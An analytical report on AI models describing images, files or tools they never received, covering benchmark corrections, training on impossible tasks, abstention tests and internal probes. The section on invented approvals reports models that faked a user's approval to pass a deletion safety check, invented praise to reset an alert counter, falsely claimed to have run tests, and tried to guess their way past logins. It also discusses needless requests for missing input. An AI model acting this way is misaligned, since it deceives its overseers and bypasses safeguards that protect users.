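| Benchmark and model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Ratio | Ratio corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
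| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
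| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The paper states that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Its own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. Images added 36.7 percentage points to a score of 32.1% on MicroVQA, and 39.9 points to a score of 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM.

The ratios for these three benchmarks average about 0.63, near the bottom of the reported range, so the others must raise the overall average. One of them, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. Random guessing would get about half of those right, which is 62.5% of an 80% score.

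### Taking out the lucky guesses

The last column of the table removes the effect of guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks one of n options at random for the rest. Its accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)/n, and solving for k gives:

k = (a − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

With four options, GPT-5.1's score of 47.9% on MMMU-Pro without images corresponds to knowing 30.6% of the answers and guessing the rest, and its 76.0% with images corresponds to knowing 68%. Correcting for guessing lowers the ratio of the result without images to the result with them from 0.63 to 0.45. Models can often rule out an option or two before guessing, and the formula counts this as partial knowledge.

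The correction depends on the number of options, and for MMMU-Pro that number is in doubt. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of the benchmark: one with four options, one with usually ten, and one in which the whole question is part of a screenshot or photo. The official score is the average of the last two, where random choice gets under 13%. Asadi and colleagues say their questions have four options, but their scores with images are identical to those in Google DeepMind's published table for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), written for a later release, explains that the company reports the official average and takes most figures for rival models from their developers.

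So the 47.9% probably comes from the easy version and the 76.0% from the two harder ones. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard, provides a better match, because it uses the four-option version with images:

| Model | With images, four options | Ratio | Ratio corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.3% | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 0.51 | 0.31 |

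If Asadi and colleagues used ten options, the corrected ratio for GPT-5.1 would be about 0.55. They probably did not, in which case GPT-5.1 achieves about two fifths of its performance with the pictures from the text alone. That is much less than 70% to 80%, but still a lot for a benchmark meant to test vision.

### Knowledge, clues and leaked questions

A model can correctly answer a question about a picture without inventing the picture. Yue and colleagues give an example from Llama-3-70B, which can't take in images, answering a question about the stages of a virus infection labelled in a figure. It replied that it did not see the image but that the usual sequence pointed to option A, which was right. That reply contains no mirage, but it would still raise the model's score on a test run without images.

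Yue and colleagues had tried to remove such questions when they built MMMU-Pro. They gave the questions without images to four text-only models, ten times each, and excluded a question if at least three of the models got it right more than half the time. GPT-5.1 still scored 47.9% on the remaining questions. The filtering models date from 2024 or earlier, so a stronger model may know more of the answers or be better at using clues in the answer options.

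How much the picture matters depends on the kind of question. Ahmed and colleagues gave 4,751 questions to five models, among them the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the images:

| Benchmark | Correct without images | Correct with images | Replies that reported the missing image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 12% | 89% | 43% |
| TextVQA (text in photos) | 9% | 84% | 49% |
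| VQA-RAD (chest X-rays only) | 31% | 67% | 36% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% | 13% |
| MicroVQA | 57% | 60% | under 1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 41% | 43% | 3% |

The models noticed the missing image most often when the question couldn't be answered without it, such as a question about the total on an invoice. Every question in the bottom three rows is multiple choice, and the models mostly just chose an option. The format seems to account for much of this difference. Within a single format, Ahmed and colleagues found little or no link between how much the images helped and how often models answered without them, except perhaps for yes/no questions, for which they had little data.

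The images added only three points on MicroVQA here but nearly 37 for Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier test. Ahmed and colleagues limited most answers to 128 tokens, while Asadi and colleagues let the models reason at length. A small gain from images can therefore mean that the questions don't need them or that the models had too few tokens to reason about them.

A model may also have memorized a question and its answer from its training data. The questions in all these benchmarks are public, and VQA-RAD takes its images and cases from MedPix, a free online database. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark. They suggest that it had learned the benchmark's patterns and possibly some leaked test questions. The name could also help without any memorization, since "MicroVQA" indicates that the picture comes from a microscope.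 Rewording the questions without changing the facts would help to distinguish memorized answers from those based on general knowledge.

### A text-only model that beat the radiologists

The clearest evidence that the questions contain clues to their answers comes from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, which has three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out test questions, it outperformed every commercial model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations described X-ray findings and were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

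Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the result, because the original Qwen model came out about nine months before the benchmark and the final test set was private. The model must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answer options are written. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus takes the result as a sign that something is "deeply wrong".

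This result shows that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't prove that a model can read X-rays. It is weaker evidence about what the commercial models do, because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. The radiologists had not, and as far as anyone outside the companies knows, neither had the commercial models. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, the images still raised average accuracy on ReXVQA from 61% to 74%.

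Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between descriptions of real and missing images, so a reader can't be sure from a model's explanation whether it used the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore looks for signs of whether it did in the model's internal state.

### Deleting the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a way to repair existing benchmarks. Every model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images. The evaluator then deletes each question that any model got right and compares the models, with images, on the rest.

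| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 (23%) | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 (26%) | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 (25%) | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

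Much of the deletion could be due to luck. If three models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on 49% of questions with five options and 58% of questions with four. Adding more models would delete more questions. Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to their five models, and it flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions. Independent random guessing would have flagged 70%, but real models tend to make the same guesses, so they flag fewer. The rule flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions other than yes/no ones, where a lucky guess is rare.

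B-Clean also deletes questions for which a model needed the picture. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 717 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, and B-Clean deleted about 661 of these. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro answered only 335 correctly. So it needed the picture to get at least 326 of the deleted questions right, nearly a third of the benchmark. B-Clean deleted them because another model had picked the right option without the picture.

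The remaining questions are unusual because all three models answered them wrongly without the image. Their text may suggest a wrong answer, or the official answer may itself be wrong. On MicroVQA, the models then scored 15% to 23% with the images, about what random choice among five options would give. The drop from over 60% is therefore a poor measure of how much of the original score the models could have earned without the images.

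Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady score on MMMU-Pro probably results from mixing versions of the benchmark. All three models drop by 13 to 16 points relative to Vals AI's four-option scores.

Asadi and colleagues present the cleaned scores as a relative comparison and point out that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, and after cleaning they were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. Differences this small could easily reverse in another run.

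### Telling the model that it has to guess

Benchmark designers usually look for questions that don't need the picture by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without saying so. They told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess from its knowledge and write down its reason. Its accuracy was lower with these instructions on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without them in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five, and equally well in two. If neither prompt had an advantage, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand comparisons.

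The researchers suggest that the model works in two ways. When it treats its answer as a guess, it reasons cautiously from the text. When it behaves as if it had a picture, it constructs a plausible image, drawing on associations and hidden patterns that it otherwise leaves unused. They acknowledge that they infer this from scores, without evidence from inside the model.

The drop may have simpler causes. A model told to guess may reason for less time. The phrase "based on your knowledge" may discourage it from using clues in the wording of the options, which are legitimate to use in a guess but aren't knowledge. A cautious model might also reply that it can't tell, which would count as a wrong answer. The added text also contradicts the rest of the prompt, which still tells the model to answer from the image.

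Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. In one prompt, they would state that the image is missing but ask for the most accurate answer possible. In another, they would ask for reasons without mentioning the image. They would then compare the length of the reasoning in each. If the drop appeared whenever the prompt included the fact that the image was missing, however the request was worded, this would support the theory of two modes.

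Whatever the cause, the finding matters to people who build benchmarks, because a model may miss a question when told to guess but get it right when nobody mentions the missing image. Yue and colleagues' filter may have let some of these questions through, since it required models to answer even when they said they needed the image.

### Newer models, blank images and wrong images

Leaderboard scores don't show whether models now describe missing images less often, because the tests include the images. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 90.6% on the four-option MMMU-Pro, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on that benchmark because the top scores were so close together. OpenAI has tested its own models on questions with the images removed.

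Ahmed and colleagues provide the closest thing to an independent retest on later models. When the images were left out, an average of about 61% of replies across 4,751 questions and five models answered without mentioning the problem, 23% reported the missing image, and 16% were empty. The test differs from Phantom-0 because nearly half of the questions were multiple choice, and a short answer need not describe a picture. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images and 38% of those with them, perhaps because it reached the 128-token limit before giving an answer. Its results are therefore little guide to whether it would notice a missing image in normal use.

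Larger models do somewhat better. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45% with 7 billion parameters to 39% with 32 billion and 28% with 72 billion. But Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a commercial model sometimes had a higher rate than an older one.

An ordinary program can catch a missing image by checking that a file is attached before it sends the question, but it can't easily catch a wrong one. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen model another image of the same kind, such as a different patient's X-ray, it answered as though it had the right one 37.5% of the time, compared with 23.7% for an unrelated image and 73.9% for a black one. Asadi and colleagues suggest asking each question with and without its image and distrusting answers that stay the same. In their companion study of a system that reads heart scans,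 checks of this kind reduced the mirage rate to zero without reducing accuracy. But comparing answers with and without an image shows only whether the image made a difference, so it can miss a wrong image that also changes the answer, such as another patient's X-ray.

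## Assistants trained to say that the input is missing

A program can check that a file is attached before it sends a question to a model, but it can't check for every kind of missing input. A user may refer to a conversation that never took place, or a search tool may stop working halfway through a task. Developers therefore also train models to tell the user when something is missing.

### Tasks made impossible on purpose

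OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in August 2025, describes such training. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tasks recreated situations in which earlier reasoning models had often bluffed. In coding tasks, the model lacked network access or hardware it needed, or the job was far too large. In tasks that required a tool such as a web browser, OpenAI switched the tool off or made it return error codes. In other requests, OpenAI left out something important, such as the image a question was about.

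OpenAI attributes the earlier bluffing to training, where a reasoning model can get a high reward by fooling the grader, even if its reasoning shows that it is unsure. OpenAI meant the impossible tasks to reverse that incentive.

OpenAI then compared the new model with its predecessor, o3, on four tests. The missing-image test used CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, with all the charts removed.

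| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the charts | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Web research with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Unanswerable questions (AbstentionBench) | 56% | 47% | 16% |

(The top three rows give the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The bottom row gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the model failed to abstain, which is one minus the recall of 0.44 and 0.53 that OpenAI reports.)

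In the coding test, gpt-5-thinking bluffed less than o3 for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. A program that checks the models' reasoning for deception also flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses to real users and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. These figures cover many kinds of deception, some of them minor, so they are weak evidence about missing input in particular.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its training on these tasks, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version trained without them. But a general improvement doesn't easily explain the pattern in the table, because failures fell steeply only in the situations that the training had recreated.

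### Twenty collections of unanswerable questions

The test in the bottom row, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), comes from outside OpenAI and draws over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others are unclear about what the user wants or leave out a fact the answer depends on. One gives the dose of a dog's medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't state her weight.

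A reply counts as abstention if it expresses doubt or points out what is missing, even if it answers part of the question. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

For three of the datasets, the researchers removed information much as OpenAI did. They took mathematics and science problems, deleted everything before the final question, and kept the intact versions as answerable controls. A word problem about a shopping trip might become "How much money does she have left?"

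None of the models, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, did well on every set of questions. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages. Size made almost no difference among the Llama models, which had from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, s1.1 and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained on, often by inventing the missing fact and calculating with it. When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained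 about as often as before on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, also from 2025, similarly reports that reasoning models can recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, part of the problem lies in what the models report, and rewarding them for saying that they can't answer could change that without making them any better at noticing missing information.

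Kirichenko and colleagues studied how training affects abstention, or declining to answer, by testing Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example answers and then on preferences between answers improved abstention on most kinds of question. But abstention on questions with missing facts dropped sharply during training on examples, possibly because few of the examples had such questions. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention again. The researchers suspect that such rewards train a model to commit to an answer, which fits the theory that scoring rules encourage guessing.

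One weakness of the comparison is that the program cut off its reasoning models after 4,000 tokens of thinking and forced a final answer, which may have kept doubts raised in the reasoning out of that answer. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different reasoning-effort settings were mixed. But the Tülu result doesn't depend on this cutoff, and it supports the same conclusion.

### Why the general test improved so little

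The most obvious reason for the small gain on AbstentionBench is that most of its questions don't resemble OpenAI's training tasks. Saying that an image is missing is a different skill from rejecting a false premise or recognising that a question is a matter of opinion, so a model could learn the first perfectly and improve little on the others.

Some of the gaps are also easier to notice than others. A disabled browser returns an error code, and a question about "the chart" is clearly incomplete when no chart is attached. The question about the dog makes sense as written, so the model has to work out that the calculation needs a weight. Training may have taught gpt-5-thinking to react to obvious signs of a missing input without making it much better at checking whether it has all the facts.

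The judge's errors probably make the improvement look slightly smaller than it was. If OpenAI used the same judge, and it errs equally often in both directions, an accuracy of 88% means that a true recall of r is measured as 0.88r + 0.12(1 − r). Solving for r corrects the measured 0.44 to 0.42 and the measured 0.53 to 0.54. The gain is then 12 points instead of 9, still far below the 78 points on the missing-image test.

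Results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, also hint that training gpt-5-thinking to report missing input did little to make it admit that it didn't know a fact. Without web access, o3 answered 54% of the questions correctly and 46% wrongly, so it almost never declined. gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, so it declined about 5% of the time, far less often than it admitted that a chart was missing.

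OpenAI reports only one AbstentionBench score per model. Separate scores for the six kinds of question would show whether the model improved mainly on questions with missing facts, which most resemble its training.

### Unfilled templates and missing tools

Anthropic tests for the same failures under the name "input hallucination", meaning that a model invents something about its own context, such as a file it never received or a tool it doesn't have. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two sets of 500 prompts for which the right response is to point out what is missing. One set asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database without the tool it needs. Prompts in the other set contain a template with an unfilled blank, name an attachment that isn't there, or refer to an earlier conversation that never happened.

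When they lacked a tool, earlier Claude models often wrote out a call to it followed by an invented result, as though a command had run. We would expect this from a model that falls back on its prior, because output normally follows a command in its training transcripts. Mythos Preview consistently said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command for the user to run.

The caption of the results chart describes hallucination rates, but the bars show the share of replies without a hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, interprets the bars this way and gives 84.8% and 93.8% for Mythos Preview. That must be right, because Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate, and its bars are the highest. A news story, *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92 honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), misreported the same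 kind of figures for the next model as hallucination rates of around 90%. A neighbouring chart in the Mythos card seems to be mislabelled too. The LessWrong post *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest or does the system card* points out that its caption reads "Dishonesty rate", though the context suggests that it shows honesty.

Turned into hallucination rates, the figures from the summary and the news story are as follows:

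| Model | Tool missing | Context missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.9% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 19.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.5% | 8.2% |

The 74% for Opus 4.6 overstates how often that model fails, because Anthropic selected prompts on which it tended to hallucinate. This selection probably also raises the failure rates of closely related models, so the fall from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview may look steeper than it would on ordinary requests. With 500 prompts in each set, the margin of error is about three points for the newer models. Opus 4.7 therefore probably did better than Mythos Preview when a tool was missing, but the two-point difference on missing context could be due to chance.

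### Tests that later reports left out

These rates are hard to follow through 2026 because Anthropic kept changing what it reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, has a section on missing context but none on missing tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published three weeks later, has neither section. Opus 4.7 still made something up on about one missing-tool prompt in ten, so the test was not yet too easy to be useful.

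By September, Anthropic was using a broader measure in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In an automated audit, one model interviews the new model in about 4,100 simulated scenarios, and another scores the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 scored significantly better than earlier models on input hallucination. But this score also counts cases in which the model misrepresents a file it did receive, and Anthropic warns that the absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios. The result therefore shows that Mythos 5.1 invents less than its predecessors, but not how often it does so when an attachment is missing.

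OpenAI's reporting changed in a similar way. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has no table for missing images or broken tools among its safety tests. Instead, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model write a new last reply to each, and used a program to label deceptive replies.

Such a test reflects everyday use better than a set of impossible tasks does, but it can miss failures in rare situations. Suppose one conversation in a thousand refers to an image that never arrived. If the model went from answering as if it had seen the image in 9% of these conversations to doing so in 90%, the overall rate of deception would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

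OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) doesn't mention missing images or broken tools. It is a short list of highlights from a longer card, so the omission doesn't show that OpenAI stopped testing for them. The overview reports that the model is better at staying within its authorised scope and refuses needlessly less often.

### Why OpenAI found 9% and others found over 60%

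OpenAI's 9% seems to conflict with two other results. Asadi and colleagues found an average of more than 60% in their Phantom-0 test, which included GPT-5, and Ahmed and colleagues found a similar average for five models, including GPT-5.5.

Part of the conflict arises because the figures describe different models. The 9% applies only to gpt-5-thinking. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 also included a faster model, gpt-5-main, for which OpenAI gives no missing-image result. The outside figures are averages over models from several companies. If four models counted equally and GPT-5 had a rate of 9%, the other three would need to average 77% for an overall rate of 60%, which is quite possible. GPT-5.5's result is even less comparable, because most of its replies to questions without images were empty.

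In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, models reported a missing image far more often for questions about scanned documents than for multiple-choice questions about microscope images. Chart questions are more like the document questions, since a model can rarely guess the height of a bar. OpenAI's choice of benchmark may therefore have made the missing images easier to notice, but o3 still failed on 87% of the same questions.

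The wording of the prompt also matters, since telling one open model to answer directly doubled its mirage rate. OpenAI doesn't publish the prompts for its missing-image test, so outsiders can't tell whether those prompts encouraged the model to answer or left it free to object.

The graders also used different criteria. OpenAI counted deceptive responses, while Asadi and colleagues counted every reply that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. For example, out of 100 replies to a question about a missing chart, 60 might say that it is missing, nine might describe it in detail, 21 might give only a number, and ten might explain in general terms how to read such charts. A grader that counted only the detailed descriptions would record 9%, and one that counted every reply without a warning would record 40%. The GPT-5 card doesn't explain how OpenAI's grader treats a reply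 that gives only a number.

Finally, OpenAI tested its model on a situation it had trained the model to handle. Phantom-0's questions about birds, handwriting and licence plates may resemble the training examples less than questions about charts do.

The effects of question type and instructions are the best supported, because Ahmed and colleagues measured them. We can only guess how much the grader or the amount of reasoning contributes. Running gpt-5-thinking on both sets of questions, with the same settings and both graders, would resolve most of the uncertainty. Until then, the 9% is good evidence that OpenAI's training worked on questions about missing charts, but weak evidence of how often GPT-5 would describe a missing photograph.

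### Invented approvals and unrun tests

Models also invent inputs in real work, and the best-documented cases come from the companies' own monitoring. In one case listed in Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5, the model reported testing its work from end to end when it hadn't. In another, it concluded that it had found a security flaw, based on a test it never ran.

Fable 5.1 sometimes invented messages from its users. In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Anthropic found that the model passed it by quoting an approval the user had never written. In another, the model had to count consecutive alerts that no human had responded to. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Each case belongs to a group of behaviours that Anthropic saw in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses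 it monitored.

False reports are more common in training, where tasks are harder. On a set of training tasks that several models shared, Anthropic's classifier flagged 0.59% of attempts by Opus 4.6 and 0.18% of attempts by Mythos 5.1 because the final report contradicted what the model had done. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

Training can also reward guessing by accident. Some of the tasks for Mythos 5.1 opened on a login screen, but the prompt didn't include a password. These tasks were in effect impossible, like OpenAI's, but training rewarded models that got past the screen, for example by trying "admin" and "admin123". Anthropic then built new tasks that also lacked a password, and every Claude model it tested tried to guess or find one every time. In around 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways to get past the login.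 Because the older models guessed too, the result doesn't show how much this training added. Anthropic has temporarily removed about half of its computer-use training environments because they rewarded such tricks or made them possible.

### What it costs to ask too often

A model that always replied that something was missing would get a perfect score on OpenAI's missing-image test and on both of Anthropic's prompt sets, because every prompt in them lacks something. To detect this, a test also needs complete prompts.

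AbstentionBench includes them, and it measures precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were justified. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high, so they concentrated on recall. They also wrote an instruction that describes when a model shouldn't give a definite answer. It raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, so it is an easy option for developers who can't retrain a model.

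High precision on a benchmark doesn't guarantee high precision in use, however, because real requests are rarely incomplete. Suppose a model notices 53% of the gaps and wrongly reports one in 5% of complete requests:

| 1,000 requests | Justified reports of a gap | Needless reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are incomplete | 265 | 25 | 91% |
| 2% are incomplete | about 11 | 49 | 18% |

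The model behaves the same way in both rows, but in the bottom row, more than four in five of its warnings about missing input are false. Users who often have to explain that the file is attached may start to ignore the warning.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking sometimes requested unnecessary confirmations, and it tracks this for GPT-5.4 as one of the deceptive behaviours in its tests on representative conversations. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic conversations about health, GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI, one strength of this change is better answers when the user has already supplied enough information, and one weakness is fewer questions when information might be missing. The overall score hardly moved, from 63.3% to 62.6%, even though the change could matter a great deal to a patient who forgot to mention a medicine.

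Declining to answer can lose few correct answers when a model would mostly have been wrong. OpenAI reports that o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. The successor evidently declined about half of the questions, and it avoided roughly 25 wrong answers for every correct answer it lost. Those questions test knowledge, though. When the input is complete and the model could have used it, asking for it again means the user doesn't get a good answer that the model could have given.

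Figures on over-refusal mostly cover harmless requests that a model declines on safety grounds, so they don't measure how often a model wrongly says that its input is missing. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused harmless requests much less often than earlier models while becoming more honest in its work as an agent. This shows that a model can improve on both at once, but a model that never refuses a harmless request may still ask for a document it already has.

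Anthropic could measure how often the model wrongly reports a gap by filling in the blanks and supplying the attachments in its 500 prompts with missing context, then running them again.

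## What the cases show about confabulation, calibration and honesty

A model that describes a missing X-ray may have no internal sign that the X-ray is missing, or it may have one that doesn't affect its answer. These failures look the same to users but need different remedies. If a model already detects missing inputs, developers can reward it for reporting them. Otherwise it has to learn to detect them first.

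### Signs of silence inside Whisper

Whisper computes one such sign itself, the no-speech probability, but it often writes a sentence even when that probability is high.

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, from June 2026, describes a search of the encoder for an earlier sign. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal values. They averaged the values in each encoder layer over a clip and trained a probe on 61,896 noise clips to predict whether Whisper's text would get past the silence rule.

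They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that the probe correctly ranks a random clip whose text gets through against a random clip whose text doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For Whisper-large-v3, the average over all layers was 0.77 on new clips, and deeper layers did better. Probes that used the entries of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw values averaged 0.80. A probe trained on 930 clips from one collection reached only 0.57 on city noise.

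The encoder's values therefore contain information about which noises will produce text. But all the clips came from collections of non-speech sounds, so the task did not require the probes to distinguish speech from non-speech. Some of the signal may come from stray voices, since the AUC on one collection fell from 0.76 to 0.70 when the researchers left out clips labelled as speech, music or human sounds. Training the same probes on a mixture of speech and noise would show more directly whether the encoder's values indicate that nobody is speaking.

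### Two proposed kinds of mirage

*Mirage Probes*, also from June 2026, applies the method to models that answer questions about pictures. In the main experiments, the models received the picture, and the researchers looked for answers that the models would have given without it.

They asked each question with and without its image. If both answers were the same and used similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like". If the model objected when the image was missing, they labelled the answer given with the image "non-mirage-like". They excluded cases where the model answered both times but differently.

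A probe could cheat by learning which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times, and they looked for pairs of wordings, about the same image, that led to different labels. They also trained a classifier on only the words of the answers, for comparison. Guessing would score about 50%:

| Model and benchmark | Probe on internal values | Classifier using only words | Probe on the change when the image is removed |
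|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

The ordinary probe beat the word classifier in every row, though by three points or less in two of them. The much higher accuracy in the last column is probably partly a result of how the researchers defined a mirage, which was by comparing the answers with and without the image. If the two answers are almost identical, the internal values averaged over their words will tend to be similar too.

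The researchers suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. With a "spurious image", the model forms internal content as though it had seen a picture. With a "textual bias", it answers from the question's wording alone. This distinction resembles the one Asadi and colleagues proposed between mirage and guessing modes.

Their evidence comes mainly from VQA-RAD, the set of questions about medical scans, where the probes worked best. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the questions with mirage-like answers there required the image, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the question's text helps a model find the right answer:

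PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, this means the question typically made the right answer 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro and a third less likely on VQA-RAD. The researchers reason that if the text of a VQA-RAD question helps so little, the model must be drawing on something like an imagined scan.

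There are simpler explanations. GPT-5-mini also judged that 99% of the VQA-RAD questions with non-mirage-like answers required the image, so its ratings don't distinguish the mirages from other answers in that benchmark. VQA-RAD has free-form and yes/no questions, while the other two benchmarks are multiple choice, and this difference could also affect probe accuracy. When the researchers trained separate probes on questions that did and didn't require the image, accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%, although separating two mechanisms should have made each easier to detect. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis. If it is right, removing guessable questions from the training data would reduce textual biases but not spurious images.

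### A readable signal may do nothing

A probe can find information that the network never uses. For example, a network that diagnoses disease from X-rays may encode the scanner's brand, because the brand affects the image, and a probe could learn to identify it. That wouldn't show that the brand influences the diagnosis. To test that, researchers have to change the signal the probe found and see whether the diagnosis changes.

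The Whisper researchers did this too. Shifting the encoder's raw values towards the average for clips that produced no text lowered the share of noise clips that produced text only from 86.9% to 82.4%, even though a probe could read the difference from those values. Shifting selected autoencoder entries worked much better, so part of the signal does affect the output. But some of that gain came from the autoencoder itself, since passing the values through it unshifted already lowered the share to about 79%, averaged over the layers.

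The evidence of this kind is stronger for unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. In the middle layers, they found one autoencoder entry that was active for known names such as LeBron James and another for invented ones, such as the player "Wilson Brown" or the song "Turquoise Submarine". The same two entries showed this pattern for all four types of name.

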